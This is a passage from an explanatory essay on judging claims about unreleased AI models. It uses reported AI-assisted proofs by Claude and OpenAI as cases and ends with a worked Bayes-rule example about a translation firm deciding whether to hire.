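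People can also overcorrect. After the proof appeared, bettors on one prediction market raised the chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by the end of 2027 from 5% to more than 50%. The problem is whether every puzzle whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz, who takes fast AI progress very seriously, called the jump an overreaction. A proof of one theorem is some evidence that others will be proved soon, but P versus NP may need quite different ideas.

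### What a published result reveals about a hidden model

A correct proof is excellent evidence that someone using the unreleased model could produce it. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do for anyone else, because readers see the finished proof and may know little about the help, money or failed attempts behind it.

Alpöge's announcement didn't say which model he had used. Forshaw and others later reported that it was an unreleased version of Claude, but a subscriber who read the first headlines could easily have credited the version she already used.

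The model had human help. After graduating in 2014, Alpöge told an interviewer that he dreamed of solving this problem, and he had the training to recognise a promising idea. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. A rival company may have helped too. The timeline in Alpöge's note starts on 6 October with the "Stepanov determinant". Mowshowitz identifies this as an OpenAI announcement, but other accounts of the timeline don't make that connection.

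Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros have a real part of ½, and in August Claude raised this to 67.2%. The result is a useful comparison because the person prompting Claude was not a mathematician. Anthropic says that a staff member, Jarred Sumner, asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and afterwards mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Claude chose the mathematics. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, including Alpöge, examined the result, and two outside experts looked at the paper. The August work is therefore better evidence of what the model could do alone, even though the theorem was much less important.

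**Failed attempts.** Anthropic reported in August that Claude's first 650 ideas had all failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which tested ideas against known zeros and criticised one another's work. It never proved the hypothesis, which was the task he had set. By November, Alpöge and Claude had succeeded. A better model, an expert's guidance or more computing time may explain the difference. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without knowing which version Alpöge used and how often it had failed.

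Claude produced 31 million tokens of output in August, which would cost $775 at an assumed price of $25 per million. That estimate leaves out input tokens, and the real price of running an unreleased model could be very different. ENTER.CO reports that OpenAI's September work on Navier–Stokes cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems in parallel. If both cost figures are roughly right, a university department could afford the first kind of project but probably not the second. ENTER.CO says the Riemann work took about six weeks but gives no cost for it.

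OpenAI also used Lean for the Navier–Stokes result. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted that Buckmaster had posted his own progress with Alpöge a few hours earlier. Buckmaster held back one of his results because the Lean check had not finished. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". The dispute doesn't affect whether the theorems are correct, but it shows that rival companies care a great deal about who gets the credit.

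On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the same unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Understanding AI reports 706 significant results, and the figures may differ because it counted results rather than papers. Luck or one expert's guidance is less likely to explain so many results than to explain a single theorem. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

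A collection of successes doesn't give a success rate. If the model attempted 1,000 problems, 722 solutions would be a 72% success rate. If it attempted 72,200, the rate would be 1%. Either would be remarkable, but a research group deciding whether to rely on the model would need to know how many problems OpenAI tried and whether it chose them before seeing which ones the model could solve.

People also disagree about how far mathematical ability carries over to other work. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work for anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Understanding AI suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A proof has a clear right answer that a computer can check millions of times, so the Riemann result bears most directly on tasks of that kind, such as finding software flaws, and is weak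 evidence about whether the model gives sound advice to a patient.

### What to ask about a claim

Suppose Marta runs a small translation firm and is about to hire two legal translators. A reviewer with early access to an unreleased model posts that it translates contracts perfectly. Marta should find out which version the reviewer used and whether customers will get the same one, since she can't tell from the model's name alone.

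She should then ask what access the reviewer had. Two weeks of using the model on real contracts counts for much more than an hour with a company employee choosing the examples. Knowing how many translations the reviewer tried and how many were bad also helps.

The terms of access matter because they may have kept bad news out of the review. Marta can ask whether the company saw the review before publication, and whether the reviewer was free to publish an unfavourable one. An NDA may prevent a full answer, but even "I can't discuss the terms" is useful to know. She should also ask about payments, shares and future invitations. A critic who works for a competitor also has a conflict of interest.

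Her last question is what an outsider could check. The reviewer might publish 20 contracts with all 20 translations, including the poor ones. Better still, Marta could send ten contracts that have never been online and ask for every result. If the company won't allow this before release, she can run the test herself afterwards, and she loses little by keeping her plans flexible until then.

Most of these questions would have counted against Alpöge's claim. On the first day outsiders didn't know the model version or the terms of his access, and he worked for the company whose product he was praising. But they could check the whole proof, so these problems hardly affected whether to believe the theorem. They matter more to a business considering buying Claude because of the result. The anonymous employees who spoke to Axios that month were in nearly the opposite position, since speaking up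 was against their financial interest but readers could check very little of what they said.

### A calculation with assumed numbers

Marta can make her reasoning more exact with Bayes' rule, the same calculation that showed how much an employee's refusal to answer reveals. Let *p* be her estimate before the evidence arrives that the model is a real advance in legal translation. Let *a* be the chance of seeing this evidence if the advance is real, and *b* the chance of seeing it if it isn't. Her new estimate is

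*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose she starts at 20%. Early reviewers praise a real advance 90% of the time, but they also praise an ordinary model 60% of the time, for all the reasons above. One favourable review therefore gives

0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

Now suppose the company publishes a result that outsiders can check, such as a high score on contracts that an independent group chose and kept secret. She thinks a company with a real advance would produce such a result half the time, and a company without one only 5% of the time:

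0.20 × 0.50 / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%

Even when the advance is real, the checkable result is less likely to appear than praise, but it moves her estimate much further because it is 10 times as likely to appear when the advance is real as when it isn't. Praise is only 1.5 times as likely. She can use the same assumptions to weigh other kinds of news.

| What Marta learns | Chance if the advance is real | Chance if it isn't | Her new estimate |
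|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer praises the model | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| One reviewer does not praise it | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| Five independent reviewers all praise it | 59% | 8% | 65% |
| The company publishes a checkable result | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| The company publishes no checkable result | 50% | 95% | 12% |

A reviewer's failure to praise the model changes Marta's estimate more than praise does, because it is rarer. Five favourable reviews are strong evidence if they are independent, but if all five reviewers attended the same event and saw the same examples, she should stay near 27%. If the company could easily have published a checkable result but offers only praise, the praise and the missing result together lower her estimate to about 16%, below where she started.

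The numbers are guesses, so she should try others. If she thinks reviewers praise ordinary models 80% of the time, one good review raises her estimate only from 20% to 22%. But a strong check can outweigh a very low starting estimate. Suppose a mathematician had given Alpöge's claim a 1% chance before anyone tested the code, and believed that independent checkers would accept a false proof once in 10,000 cases and a true one 90% of the time. After they accepted it, the mathematician's estimate should have risen to about 99%.

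At 27%, Marta would probably hire both translators as planned, because she would most likely need them. At 71%, she might offer six-month contracts first and test the model on her own documents as soon as the company releases it.
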